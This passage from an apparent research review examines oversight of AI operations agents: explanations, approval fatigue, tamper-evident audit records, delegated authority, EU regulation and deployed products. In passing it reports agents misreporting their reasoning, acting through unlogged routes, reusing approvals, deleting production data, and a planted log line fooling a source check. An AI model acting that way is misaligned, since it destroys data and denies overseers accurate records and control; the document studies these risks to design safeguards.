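OpsAgent's training makes this a real possibility. A separate language model scored its reasoning on the same four qualities. The researchers averaged those scores and combined the result, using adjustable weights, with a diagnosis score of 5 if correct or 0 if incorrect. With equal weights, a wrong diagnosis with perfect reasoning scores would earn 2.5 out of 5, the same as a correct diagnosis with reasoning scores of zero.

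Luo and colleagues report that even wrong diagnoses helped engineers, because the reports contained evidence and plausible hypotheses. That is believable for a tool that leaves the repair to a person, but an agent with write access would already have acted on the wrong diagnosis.

### Effects on decisions

Controlled experiments have found that explanations can increase over-reliance, the tendency to accept an AI's advice when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve their performance compared with showing the answer and a confidence score.

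*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, who worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. This is a good argument for giving engineers evidence they can re-run in 30 seconds, rather than a long, fluent account that takes as much effort to check as a fresh investigation.

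Neither experiment tested on-call engineers. Engineers know their systems better than the participants knew the test questions, but they work under more pressure, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller. The Huawei and Lenovo studies involved working engineers but collected their opinions rather than measuring their decisions. Across the field, Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for read-only diagnosis and much less for agents that change live systems.

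A direct test would show on-call engineers a mix of sound and harmful repairs, with different kinds of explanation, under a realistic time limit. It would have to count the sound repairs they rejected as well as the harmful ones they approved, because otherwise an engineer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Approval fatigue

People review approval requests less closely when the requests keep coming and nearly all of them are harmless. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers often approved some kinds of agent action without close review. This is consistent with fatigue, but the survey can't show whether the cause was fatigue or reasonable trust.

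Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 changes a month and ten are harmful. A careful check takes two minutes and catches 80% of harmful changes, while a glance catches 20%.

| Policy | Time per month | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Check every change carefully | 33 hours | 8 of 10 |
| Glance at every change for ten seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 of 10 |
| Carefully check only the 100 riskiest, which include 8 of the harmful ones | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 6 of 10 |

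Carefully checking only the 100 changes ranked riskiest catches three times as many harmful changes as glancing at every change, and takes about half an hour longer. This advantage depends on ranking the changes well. If those 100 included only two of the harmful changes, careful checking would catch fewer than glancing does.

OpsAgent's accuracy shows how a good record can make people less careful. It was right in 97% of routine incidents, which made up about 70% of the total, and in 54% of the harder ones. In 100 typical incidents, it would make about two mistakes on the 70 routine ones and 14 on the 30 harder ones. Engineers would learn to trust it from its routine reports, but most of its errors would come in the incidents they found hardest to check.

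### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the normal work and leaves people the harder task of stepping in when something unusual happens. But people lose skills they don't practise, and someone who has only been watching a system doesn't know its current state in as much detail as someone who has been running it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

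On-call work fits this description closely. If an agent resolves the routine 70% of incidents, engineers no longer handle the easy cases from which they learned how the system normally fails, and new engineers may never handle them at all. When the agent escalates an incident, engineers will depend more on its explanation and be less able to notice a mistake in it.

Bainbridge's argument draws on studies of process operators and doesn't measure how quickly software engineers lose their skills. Her remedies still seem practical. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. The shop could have engineers diagnose one incident a week before they see the agent's report, which would also show how often the report includes something they missed.

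### Two explanations for the same restart

Suppose the shop's agent wants to restart 20 of the 40 checkout servers ten minutes after the faulty release. It might send the engineer this explanation:

> Checkout is slow because its servers are running out of memory. Restarting half of them will free memory quickly, while the other half keeps serving customers. Restarts are a standard remedy and easy to reverse. Confidence is high. Please approve now, as we lose orders with every minute of delay.

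It is short, clear and relevant, and the statement about memory is true. An engineer under pressure might well approve it. But it leaves out the new release, gives no figure for spare capacity and doesn't mention billing. A checkable explanation of the same restart would look more like this:

| Part | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Memory use has risen from 40% to 93% since the 14:00 release. It stayed near 40% all week under the old one. | Run the linked query |
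| Alternatives | A slow database is unlikely, because reads still take 12 milliseconds. A traffic surge is unlikely, because traffic is steady at 750 requests a second. A faulty release remains likely, and a restart would not remove it. | Run the two linked queries and open the release history |
| Predicted effects | Capacity will fall to 500 requests a second for a minute, and at least 15,000 requests will queue. Browsers will retry after five seconds, so billing may receive some orders twice. | Compare capacity with traffic, and open the dependency map |
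| Uncertainty | The agent has not tried a restart on one server. It does not know whether billing filters out repeated orders. | Ask the billing team |
| Stop condition | Stop if the average wait passes four seconds or billing receives a repeated order, then page an engineer. | Open the alarm settings |

The engineer can reject this restart based on its predicted effects alone, and the evidence supports rolling back the release instead. Neither conclusion depends on whether the agent's reasoning trace is accurate, because every entry in the explanation concerns the shop's systems or a test the agent has or hasn't run. This kind of explanation is therefore more robust than a trace, especially if newer models' traces become harder to interpret.

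### What each part has to do

Ordinary software should supply the evidence wherever possible, as it does in Log-Insight, so that the model can't misquote it. ARGUS's users wanted a short summary. For a proposed action, that summary should name the change and its worst likely effect as well as the diagnosis.

Listing the alternatives an agent rejected helps guard against a plausible explanation that only happens to fit the data. Rising memory use, for example, could fit either a faulty release or a traffic surge, so the agent needs a measurement that would differ between the two, such as requests per second. Bilal and colleagues would judge an agent's trail of queries partly by whether the results distinguish between explanations. An agent can still leave the true cause off its list, so an engineer should be able to add a possible cause and ask for it to be tested.

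**Predicted effects** must cover other systems as well as the one the agent is changing. In the example, they let the engineer see the risk of duplicate charges before approving the restart. They also make the agent accountable in a way a list of reasons doesn't, because the team can compare each prediction with what happened and reduce the agent's authority if it is often wrong. But the agent can't predict effects on systems that are missing from the dependency map.

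To express uncertainty, a report should list what the agent hasn't checked and how often it has been right about similar incidents. A single confidence score, like the label on ARGUS's reports, does this poorly. When OpsAgent reports on an unfamiliar fault across several components, the report should give its 54% accuracy on such faults rather than its overall 84%.

The stop condition is necessary because an engineer approves an action based on how the system looks at that moment. Software outside the agent should enforce the condition, since an agent that hasn't detected the damage has no reason to stop. The condition also needs a margin for delay. If the shop's alarm reads billing data once a minute and the restart causes 20 duplicate charges a minute, as many as 20 customers could pay twice before the agent stops.

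## Standards and law: what an audit record must contain

The software that enforces a stop condition can also write the audit record, because every command the agent sends passes through it. Suppose an engineer wants to know why 20 of the shop's checkout servers restarted at 14:10. The agent's explanation is that they were running out of memory. The debugging log has 20 lines about servers stopping and starting. Neither shows who allowed the agent to restart servers or that some customers then paid twice.

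Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026), in *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, warn that an explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. They call an agent auditable only if its record shows what information it used and when, which limits were checked by software, what it did and how anyone monitored the outcome. Debugging logs are also inadequate as audit records because developers choose what goes into them, and teams often keep only a sample or delete old lines to save space, so a missing line doesn't prove that nothing happened.

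### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write each entry to a store that the agent cannot change. They link the entries in a hash chain, in which every entry includes a fingerprint of the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and *H* is a function that gives a completely different result if its input changes at all. If someone edits entry 4, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 5.

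Despite the chain, someone who controls the whole store can recalculate every fingerprint after an edit or cut off the latest entries. Shah and Kathrotia exclude that case from their design. One remedy is to regularly give the newest fingerprint to an outsider. The Agent Flight Recorder, a system they describe, can publish fingerprints on a public ledger.

The agent might also act by a route that the harness doesn't log, a problem that Shah and Kathrotia don't solve. The shop can catch some of these actions by keeping a second log in the software that manages its servers, which receives the agent's commands. If a restart appears in that log but not in the agent's record, the shop would have reason to investigate.

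The harness must also record the source of each piece of evidence, because an attacker can write a false source into a web page or log line. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

### Whose authority the agent used

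An agent needs its own identity. If it borrows an engineer's password, the log will show only the engineer. But a name for the agent is not enough when people and agents delegate to one another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing permission systems usually reduce such a chain to its most recent caller. He would keep the whole chain and let an agent do only what every member of it may do:

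*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Suppose an on-call engineer is allowed to restart servers, roll back releases and change the database. She lets an incident agent restart servers and roll back releases until 18:00, and that agent passes only the restart permission to a repair agent. The repair agent can then restart servers until 18:00 and do nothing else, even if it finds a database password. This works only if the database checks the chain of delegation, and at PocketOS, Railway's software checked only the token.

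Tallam's prototype calculated the chain's authority correctly in every test and took less than ten microseconds per decision. He has not yet tested the full design with a live agent.

### A complete record of the restart

The record below covers the restart of 20 servers, on the assumption that the engineer approved it after reading the agent's short, confident explanation. All the entries are invented.

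| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e…, shared by every step of this repair |
| Agent | Repair agent 2, with its own credential; harness version 5.3 |
| Model | Exact model version and settings |
| Delegation | Priya Nair, on-call engineer → incident agent → repair agent; may restart checkout servers until 18:00 |
| Evidence read | Memory query at 14:09:40, showing a rise from 40% to 93%; fingerprint of the full result. No query to billing |
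| Policy checks | Open incident: passed. Other changes in progress: none. Spare capacity: not checked |
| Approval | Number 311, Priya Nair, 14:10:52, nine seconds after the request; valid for one use; fingerprint of the text she saw |
| Exact command | Restart checkout servers 1 to 20, sent at 14:10:53 |
| State before | Release 8.2 on 40 servers; 180 orders in progress on servers 1 to 20 |
| State after | At 14:11:53, all 40 servers running; 15,000 requests waiting |
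| Systems touched | Checkout directly; billing and email through checkout's orders |
| Rollback handle | No exact inverse. List of the 180 interrupted orders |
| Later effect | Added at 14:26: 300 duplicate charges since 14:11, with a list |

An audit record should include the harness version as well as the model version, because the harness also affects what an agent does. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. Without both versions, engineers could not reproduce the incident in a test.

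The approval entry shows that Priya Nair took nine seconds to approve a restart of half the servers, which is very little time to check it, and the stored text would show that the request never mentioned billing. An investigator could then see that the approval process needed fixing, which would not be clear from "approved by Priya Nair" alone. If the agent had acted under bounded autonomy, this field would name the standing rule that allowed the restart and the person responsible for that rule.

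Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou call a trace complete if it has everything a reviewer needs to reconstruct the decision, and sufficient if it also shows that the evidence supported the decision at the time. This record is complete but not sufficient, because nobody had checked spare capacity or asked billing how it handles repeated orders. Entries for missing checks are therefore as useful as entries for completed ones.

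The last row is easy to leave out because the harness cannot fill it in at 14:10. The 180 interrupted orders also would not reliably show who needs a refund, because many of the 300 duplicates came from customers whose browsers retried during the overload that followed. Billing has to add those effects later, in a new entry that refers to the first.

### Following an action across systems

Engineers already use tracing to follow a request through several programs. The first program creates a trace identifier and sends it with each call. Every program that receives the call records its part of the work, called a span, under the same identifier. Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines a common format for passing this identifier in web requests.

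Suppose the repair agent now refunds one of the duplicate charges.

1. The harness sends billing a refund request with the identifier 7c1e….
2. Billing records its work under 7c1e… and sends the identifier to the payment company with its own request.
3. The payment company may ignore the shop's identifier and start a new trace, which the standard permits. Its records are in any case closed to the shop.
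4. The company replies with a refund number, and billing stores that number under 7c1e….

The chain breaks at the third step, and the refund number reconnects it only if the reply arrives. If the reply is lost, the idempotency key on the request is the only identifier both companies have, so the shop should store the key before sending the request.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) divides the supply chain into the developer of a model, the companies that adapt it, the organisation that uses it and the people it affects. None of them has a complete picture of the system, which makes the break worse. The shop cannot read the model provider's server logs or the payment company's, so contracts need to specify in advance which identifiers each side will keep and for how long.

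A trace also follows only the calls between programs, not their consequences. When a customer's browser resends an order after the restart, it starts a new trace with no link to 7c1e…. A search for the agent's identifier would find the restart and the refund but not the duplicate charge between them. An engineer would have to connect all three by matching the restart time, the servers involved and the order numbers.

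### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a common format. Its generative AI conventions set standard names for what an agent and its model do. They are the closest thing to a shared format for agent records, but they are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026 so they could develop separately. They were still at the "Development" stage on 21 August and had no official release.

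OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the status of the fields for chat as "Development", although OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes them as mature.

The status matters because people may need a record years later. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the model provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". An investigator who searched for the new name would miss every older entry. Each record should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

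The conventions cover the agent's name and identifier, the model requested and the model that answered, the number of tokens, and operations such as calling a tool or invoking another agent. Version 1.39 added coverage of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The text of prompts and answers is not recorded by default because it often contains personal data, as OpenObserve explains. A team that keeps the default settings could know that the agent called a tool and how many tokens it used, but not what the agent had read.

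Shah and Kathrotia list what the conventions lack: labels for how trustworthy or sensitive each input is, a count of how often an agent has used an approval, a record of the instructions lost when the harness shortens a long conversation, and a link between a rollback and the exact state it restored. A company can add these fields itself, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

They tested the effect of these gaps in 240 runs, half of which had a planted fault, such as an agent reusing an old approval after a rollback.

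| Type of record | Faults found (of 120) | Sound runs wrongly flagged (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | 28 | 42 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 118 | 0 |

The comparison is biased towards the full record because the people who designed that record also chose the faults. The finding about false alarms probably applies more widely. Without lasting records of approvals, the checker couldn't tell a permitted privileged action from a forbidden one.

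### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life |
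| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 12 is much less specific than the record of the restart. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor it in use. The Act specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, so an operations agent could comply without recording a chain of delegation or a rollback handle.

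Most operations agents will probably escape these duties anyway. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions for infrastructure AI to count as high-risk, and a system must meet all of them:

- Its provider intends it as a safety component.
- It is meant for running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water.
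- A government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

The shop's agent is not a safety component, and a shop is unlikely to be a critical entity. A large cloud company might be one, but most of its operations agents would still not be safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. It excludes tools that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load.

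Under the July amendments, AI used solely for efficiency or automation is not normally a safety component, but it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The amended text seems to cover an agent that restarts the servers behind an ambulance dispatch service if a bad restart would delay the ambulances. However, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a safety component is a system that directly protects physical infrastructure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether such an agent qualifies.

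Agents already in service get a further exemption. The EU's high-risk rules apply to a system in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months could soon lose this exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes the critical infrastructure category, so it doesn't fill the gap either.

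### Banks and payment companies

Financial firms already have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554), which took effect on 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to ensure that all changes to computer systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner", whether a person, a script or an agent makes them.

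Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds more detailed requirements. Firms must keep the people or departments that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. They must also identify fallback procedures, including how to abort a change or recover from a failed one, and say who is responsible for them. Firms must document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them.

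These rules come close to making auditability and rollback preconditions for autonomous operation, because they require a record and a plan for reversing changes. They don't require the agent to explain its reasoning. Separation of duties is harder for an autonomous agent to satisfy, since an agent that proposes, approves and makes its own change would defeat the rule's purpose. A bank could perhaps approve a narrow class of changes in advance, such as rolling back any release less than an hour old, and let the agent make them. It is less clear whether supervisors will accept standing approvals for agents.

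Official advice from 2026 applies more widely but is not law. The six cyber security agencies' advice to deny agents write access to logs makes sense for any company, however the AI Act classifies its agent. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review, quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for what AI decides. Naming a person in the delegation field would help, provided that person could really have controlled the agent.

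### What the record costs

An audit record can be small. Shah and Kathrotia's entries averaged 524 bytes, and most kinds took around 20 microseconds or less to write. At that size, a run with 1,000 entries takes about half a megabyte. Malik's cloud network has 3,000 incidents a day, so one such run per incident would produce about 1.5 gigabytes a day, or 275 gigabytes in six months. The full text of logs and prompts takes more space, and an agent that works from screenshots can produce gigabytes in a single run.

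Privacy is a bigger problem, because the evidence an agent reads may include customers' names and orders, and recording it creates another copy. Shah and Kathrotia keep sensitive text in a separate data store with restricted access, and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The shop can then erase a customer's details from the data store without breaking the chain. The fingerprints must be made with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could test a list of likely email addresses against them.

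The exact command can contain a secret. A copy of the PocketOS agent's delete command would have included the token, and anyone able to read the log could have used it to delete more data. The harness should replace a password or token with a reference to it before writing the entry. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that attackers may target the stored records to steal or alter them.

Many records will go unread. Only a fifth of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did, and a busy team is unlikely to read thousands of entries a day. Software can do most of the reading, but it needs complete records. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, a monitor caught most attacks in old agent logs but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs didn't include approvals and times. Engineers will soon ignore alerts if that many are false alarms.

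### After the harm and before it

After an agent causes damage, an audit record can show which customers to refund, which change to reverse and who had the authority to prevent the damage. Engineers can also use it to check the agent's later explanation of its actions, which matters because reasoning traces can leave out what influenced them. But the record cannot undo the delay for customers who waited days for their money. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and they want more active regulation.

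The same fields can prevent harm if software reads them before the command runs. The harness can refuse to restart the servers because the spare-capacity check is missing, or refuse to delete the order backlog because the rollback handle is empty. It can also count how many times each approval has been used. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times, each time with a fresh single-use token. With a lasting count that the agent can't change, the harness would block a second restart under approval 311.

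To work as a gate, the record needs two entries, one before the action and one after. If the harness wrote only the second and crashed before writing it, the record would not show the action. Requiring the first entry creates a problem when the log is down, perhaps in the same outage the agent is trying to fix. Blocking every action would prevent unrecorded changes but could prolong the outage. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent make easily reversed changes, such as a traffic shift, while the harness saves the entries locally and sends them on later, but to prevent it from deleting data until the log is back.

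## Deployed systems and research reviews: the gap between demand and tooling

Google already uses an agent called AI Operator to investigate alerts and propose repairs. Actus, a separate control plane (software that manages other systems), decides whether each repair may run and carries out the ones it approves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues keep the two separate so that the limits on the agent stay the same however quickly the models change.

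### AI Operator and Actus

If Google's system looked after the shop, it would handle the slow checkout roughly as follows.

1. AI Operator receives the alert and runs several investigations in parallel. It draws on monitoring tools, written repair instructions and examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents.
2. It settles on a cause and picks a repair from the tools that Actus offers. It cannot run a script of its own.
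3. Actus fills in missing details, such as which servers to restart, and turns the request into an exact plan.
4. Actus does a dry run, confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. A risk score takes account of current releases, other incidents, the time of day and how much downtime the service can still afford.
5. If the incident is minor and the risk is low, Actus carries out the plan. Critical operations need an engineer's approval. Actus also asks for approval when AI Operator requests permission to act alone but the risk score is high or the live system looks abnormal.
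6. Actus checks whether the change took effect, and AI Operator waits a set time for the alert to clear. If it doesn't clear, AI Operator investigates again and proposes another repair.

Engineers can read AI Operator's reasoning trace as it works and comment on any step. If the agent can't find the cause, or the problem falls outside its limits, it passes the incident to an engineer along with everything it has found. Google's emergency "Red Button" can pause agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act alone across the whole company.

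Actus would probably have prevented the checkout overload. Google's software checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere before it takes a data centre out of service. A similar check on restarts would reject the plan to restart 20 servers at once. Restarting four at a time would pass, since it leaves capacity for 900 requests a second. But each restart would still interrupt orders, and some customers might pay twice. Once the latency alert cleared, AI Operator would treat the incident as finished unless billing had raised its own alert.

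AI Operator's published design is weaker on undo. If a repair fails, the system looks for a different one, and the paper doesn't describe it reversing the first. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list rollback after a harmful action as an ability of a fully autonomous system, a level above AI Operator's. A lack of undo could be a drawback when an incident needs more than one attempt. In the STRATUS experiments, retrying without undo solved few extra problems on one of the two benchmarks.

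Google's engineers also consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to design limits and tests instead. That is a reasonable use of scarce time, but it conflicts with Bainbridge's advice to keep operators in practice. The conflict matters because Actus hands over decisions when the risk is highest.

### What Google has measured

Google reports that a tool that suggests likely causes to on-call engineers cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in controlled comparisons. Google credits another tool, which builds a dashboard for each incident, with a reduction of about 44% on the incidents it supports. Google's paper doesn't describe a control group for the dashboards, so the two figures may not be comparable.

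Papapanagiotou and colleagues report only that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. They do not say how many it handled without approval, how often its repairs were wrong, or how often those repairs caused harm. They give one correct and one incorrect diagnosis as examples.

Google tests the agent every night on recent incidents and scores it strictly. If the reference answer were "return checkout from release 8.2 to 8.1", for example, "roll back the release" would be too vague to count as right. A separate language model grades the agent's reasoning and can file a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

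The best reference answers come from people. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which repair ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This takes little effort, but tired engineers may accept a wrong suggestion, just as they approve risky actions without reading them. Even if an agent's answer matches the reference, this shows only that it chose the same repair as an engineer, who may not have noticed the repair's effect on billing.

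### Commercial operations agents

AWS sells an operations agent, AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), which gained the ability to change customers' resources on 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026). The agent can take read-only actions by default, but customers must set up a role for it and turn the feature on before it can create or modify resources.

Every change then needs approval. The agent shows the exact operation, its target and the steps for rolling it back, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". The agent checks that the action is safe before running it, then checks that the problem is gone. This puts the product at the approved-action level and fits Microsoft developers' wish to keep a person in control of every production change.

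Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new feature and explained its permissions. For any one action, the agent's effective permission is

*P* = *R* ∩ *L* ∩ *O*

where *R* is what the customer's role allows, *L* is AWS's list of supported actions, and *O* is the operation and resources that the engineer approved. Takayama ran two staged faults. In one, an application could not reach its database because a firewall rule was missing. The agent proposed adding the rule, which *R* allowed, but the operation was not in *L* and AWS's software blocked it. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, added the route, and the application recovered.

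Even with approval, the agent will not delete servers, databases or stored files, and engineers who want to delete them must use their own credentials. It also will not change the limits on its own permissions or pass a role to another service, which could give it more power indirectly. Under the same rules, Kiro could not have deleted the Cost Explorer environment.

These limits matter because *R* can be very broad. AWS advises customers to give the agent's investigation roles only the read permissions they need. But its ready-made policy for changes allows almost everything except managing accounts and identities. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes this policy as covering "operator-approved mutations". A customer who adopts the policy relies on AWS's list, AWS's software and the engineer's judgement.

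CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, links each action to the engineer who approved it. Customers who activate the agent through AWS Support also get a journal that AWS calls immutable. But CloudTrail can expose secrets. In October, AWS warned customers not to put passwords in unrecognised request fields, because CloudTrail records those fields exactly as sent.

Rollback is a more recent addition. AWS's *Document history* (2026) lists an update on 2 December 2026 that added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling back its changes. An engineer can now read the rollback steps before approving the action, whereas PocketOS had to look for a usable copy after the damage.

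Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent gives customers more choice over its autonomy. Microsoft says the agent proposes a specific repair and then, depending on its run mode, "either waits for your approval or executes immediately". Microsoft also says it checks its permissions before acting. One company may therefore require approval while another lets the agent act alone, so a buyer can't infer an agent's autonomy level from the product's name.

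In Microsoft's promotional example for the agent, the investigation takes five minutes and making the repair by hand takes another ten. An agent that waits for approval would still make the repair itself, saving most of those ten minutes. Acting without approval saves only the wait for an engineer, which is valuable at night but perhaps not when someone is already watching. Microsoft also suggests using the agent to tighten security settings across dozens of storage accounts. If it made these changes without waiting for approval, it could apply a wrong setting to all of them before anyone noticed.

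ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT work, has an agent that writes rollback instructions for a proposed change. *Change backout plan AI agent* (ServiceNow, 2026) describes how the agent drafts a plan from similar past changes. If the agent finds none, it asks whether to continue with general best practice. A generic plan is better than none, but it may not fit the system it is meant to restore.

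AWS reports that across nine Amazon advertising teams, on average, 86% of tickets received an automatic diagnosis, investigation time fell by 58% and time to resolution improved by 33%. The 86% measures coverage, not how many of the diagnoses were correct. The data come from April and May 2026, before the agent could make changes, so they don't measure the safety of its actions.

The same advertising group is experimenting with other agents that use AWS's diagnoses and repair plans to deploy fixes autonomously. The approval gate in AWS's product covers only that product's own actions, so a customer can connect the product to another agent that makes changes without approval.

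### How strong is the published evidence?

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by how researchers tested a system, regardless of how capable the system is.

| Grade | Type of test | What a good result shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design or proposal | The design is feasible | Left out of the audit |
| E1 | Benchmark or injected faults | The system does better or worse than others on the same problems | STRATUS |
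| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | It can handle realistic problems, with the benefit of hindsight | Advice on more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
| E3 | User study, observation of live incidents, or deployment | People use it | Nissist |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and side effects | It improves outcomes | Narya |

A grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers tested. RCACopilot, one of the systems in the audit, collects diagnostic data in production and then has a language model interpret it. The deployed collector is E3 evidence for data collection, but it doesn't raise the grade of the language model's diagnoses, which researchers tested only on past incidents.

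Of the 22 systems in the audit, 14 were advisers that worked from supplied evidence, and six were investigators that chose their own queries but could not change anything. Only Nissist and STRATUS had write access. Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. Twenty on-call engineers tried it on five incidents, but the study did not examine rollback. Neither Nissist nor STRATUS has E4 evidence.

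None of the 22 worked at the approved-action level, where AWS's product operates. Twelve had some E3 evidence, but most of it concerned advice or investigation. Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence at higher levels of authority because testing an action in production exposes customers to the errors the test is meant to measure.

Narya, the only E4 example in their wider review, predates language-model agents. It predicts virtual machine failures and takes one of a few preventive actions. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and reported outcomes over 15 months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the quality of this evidence to the narrow range of actions and strict safety conditions. That supports the rival claim, although a system with a few fixed actions is much easier to test than an agent that chooses its own steps.

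On the same scale, AI Operator and AWS Ops Agent would probably get E3, since people use them. Google's tool for suggesting causes comes closer to E4 because the company compared incidents with and without it, but the published result covers speed and not side effects. Malik's figures from Microsoft's network include outcomes but have no control group.

Bilal and colleagues call the same pattern a capability–assurance gap. They reviewed 185 works, of which only 28 directly tested a language model on operations tasks. The rest covered older operations techniques, research from other fields, and standards. Such work can justify a safeguard but can't show that the safeguard works with an agent. For example, a program that checks network changes may be excellent but untested on changes proposed by an agent.

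The 28 works included 13 complete systems. Six of the eight read-only systems had evidence from production, compared with one of the five that could propose or make changes. None of the 13 had a test of the whole sequence of proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback. Because the numbers are small and no second person independently coded the works, the gap is better treated as a pattern than a precise measurement.

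Even the stronger evidence on diagnosis needs careful interpretation. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark in which agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, traced a verified path from cause to symptom in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. A test that scores only the name of the faulty service would therefore overstate how well an agent can explain a failure.

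The survey of agents with lasting memory by Ding and colleagues covers 435 works. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 deal with auditing, and 27 (about 6%) offer rollback. None of them reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has become corrupted, or what resources it requires.

Few of these works concern live operations, and a paper about improving an agent's memory may have no reason to include rollback. The 6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of operations agents that can undo their actions. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and governance, so the share across all research on such agents may be lower.

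All three reviews count published work, and companies don't publish everything they build. Zhao and colleagues excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. Their search, like Bilal and colleagues', ended in August 2026, the month AWS's agent gained write access. The reviews are therefore stronger evidence of a gap in testing than of a gap in products.

### How many clean incidents are enough?

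Google lets an agent act alone only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" but does not publish the rate it requires. Suppose an agent causes harm with probability *p* in each incident, and the incidents are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* incidents without harm is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the agent has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 incidents cleanly. A clean record of that length therefore can't rule out a harm rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. In general, the highest rate still consistent with *n* clean incidents is

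*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean incidents in a row | Highest harm rate not ruled out | Harmful incidents a month at that rate, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

These are upper limits, and the agent's true rate may be much lower. If one of the 300 incidents had caused harm, the limit would be about 1.6%, and the agent would need to handle about 173 more incidents harmlessly to bring it back to 1%.

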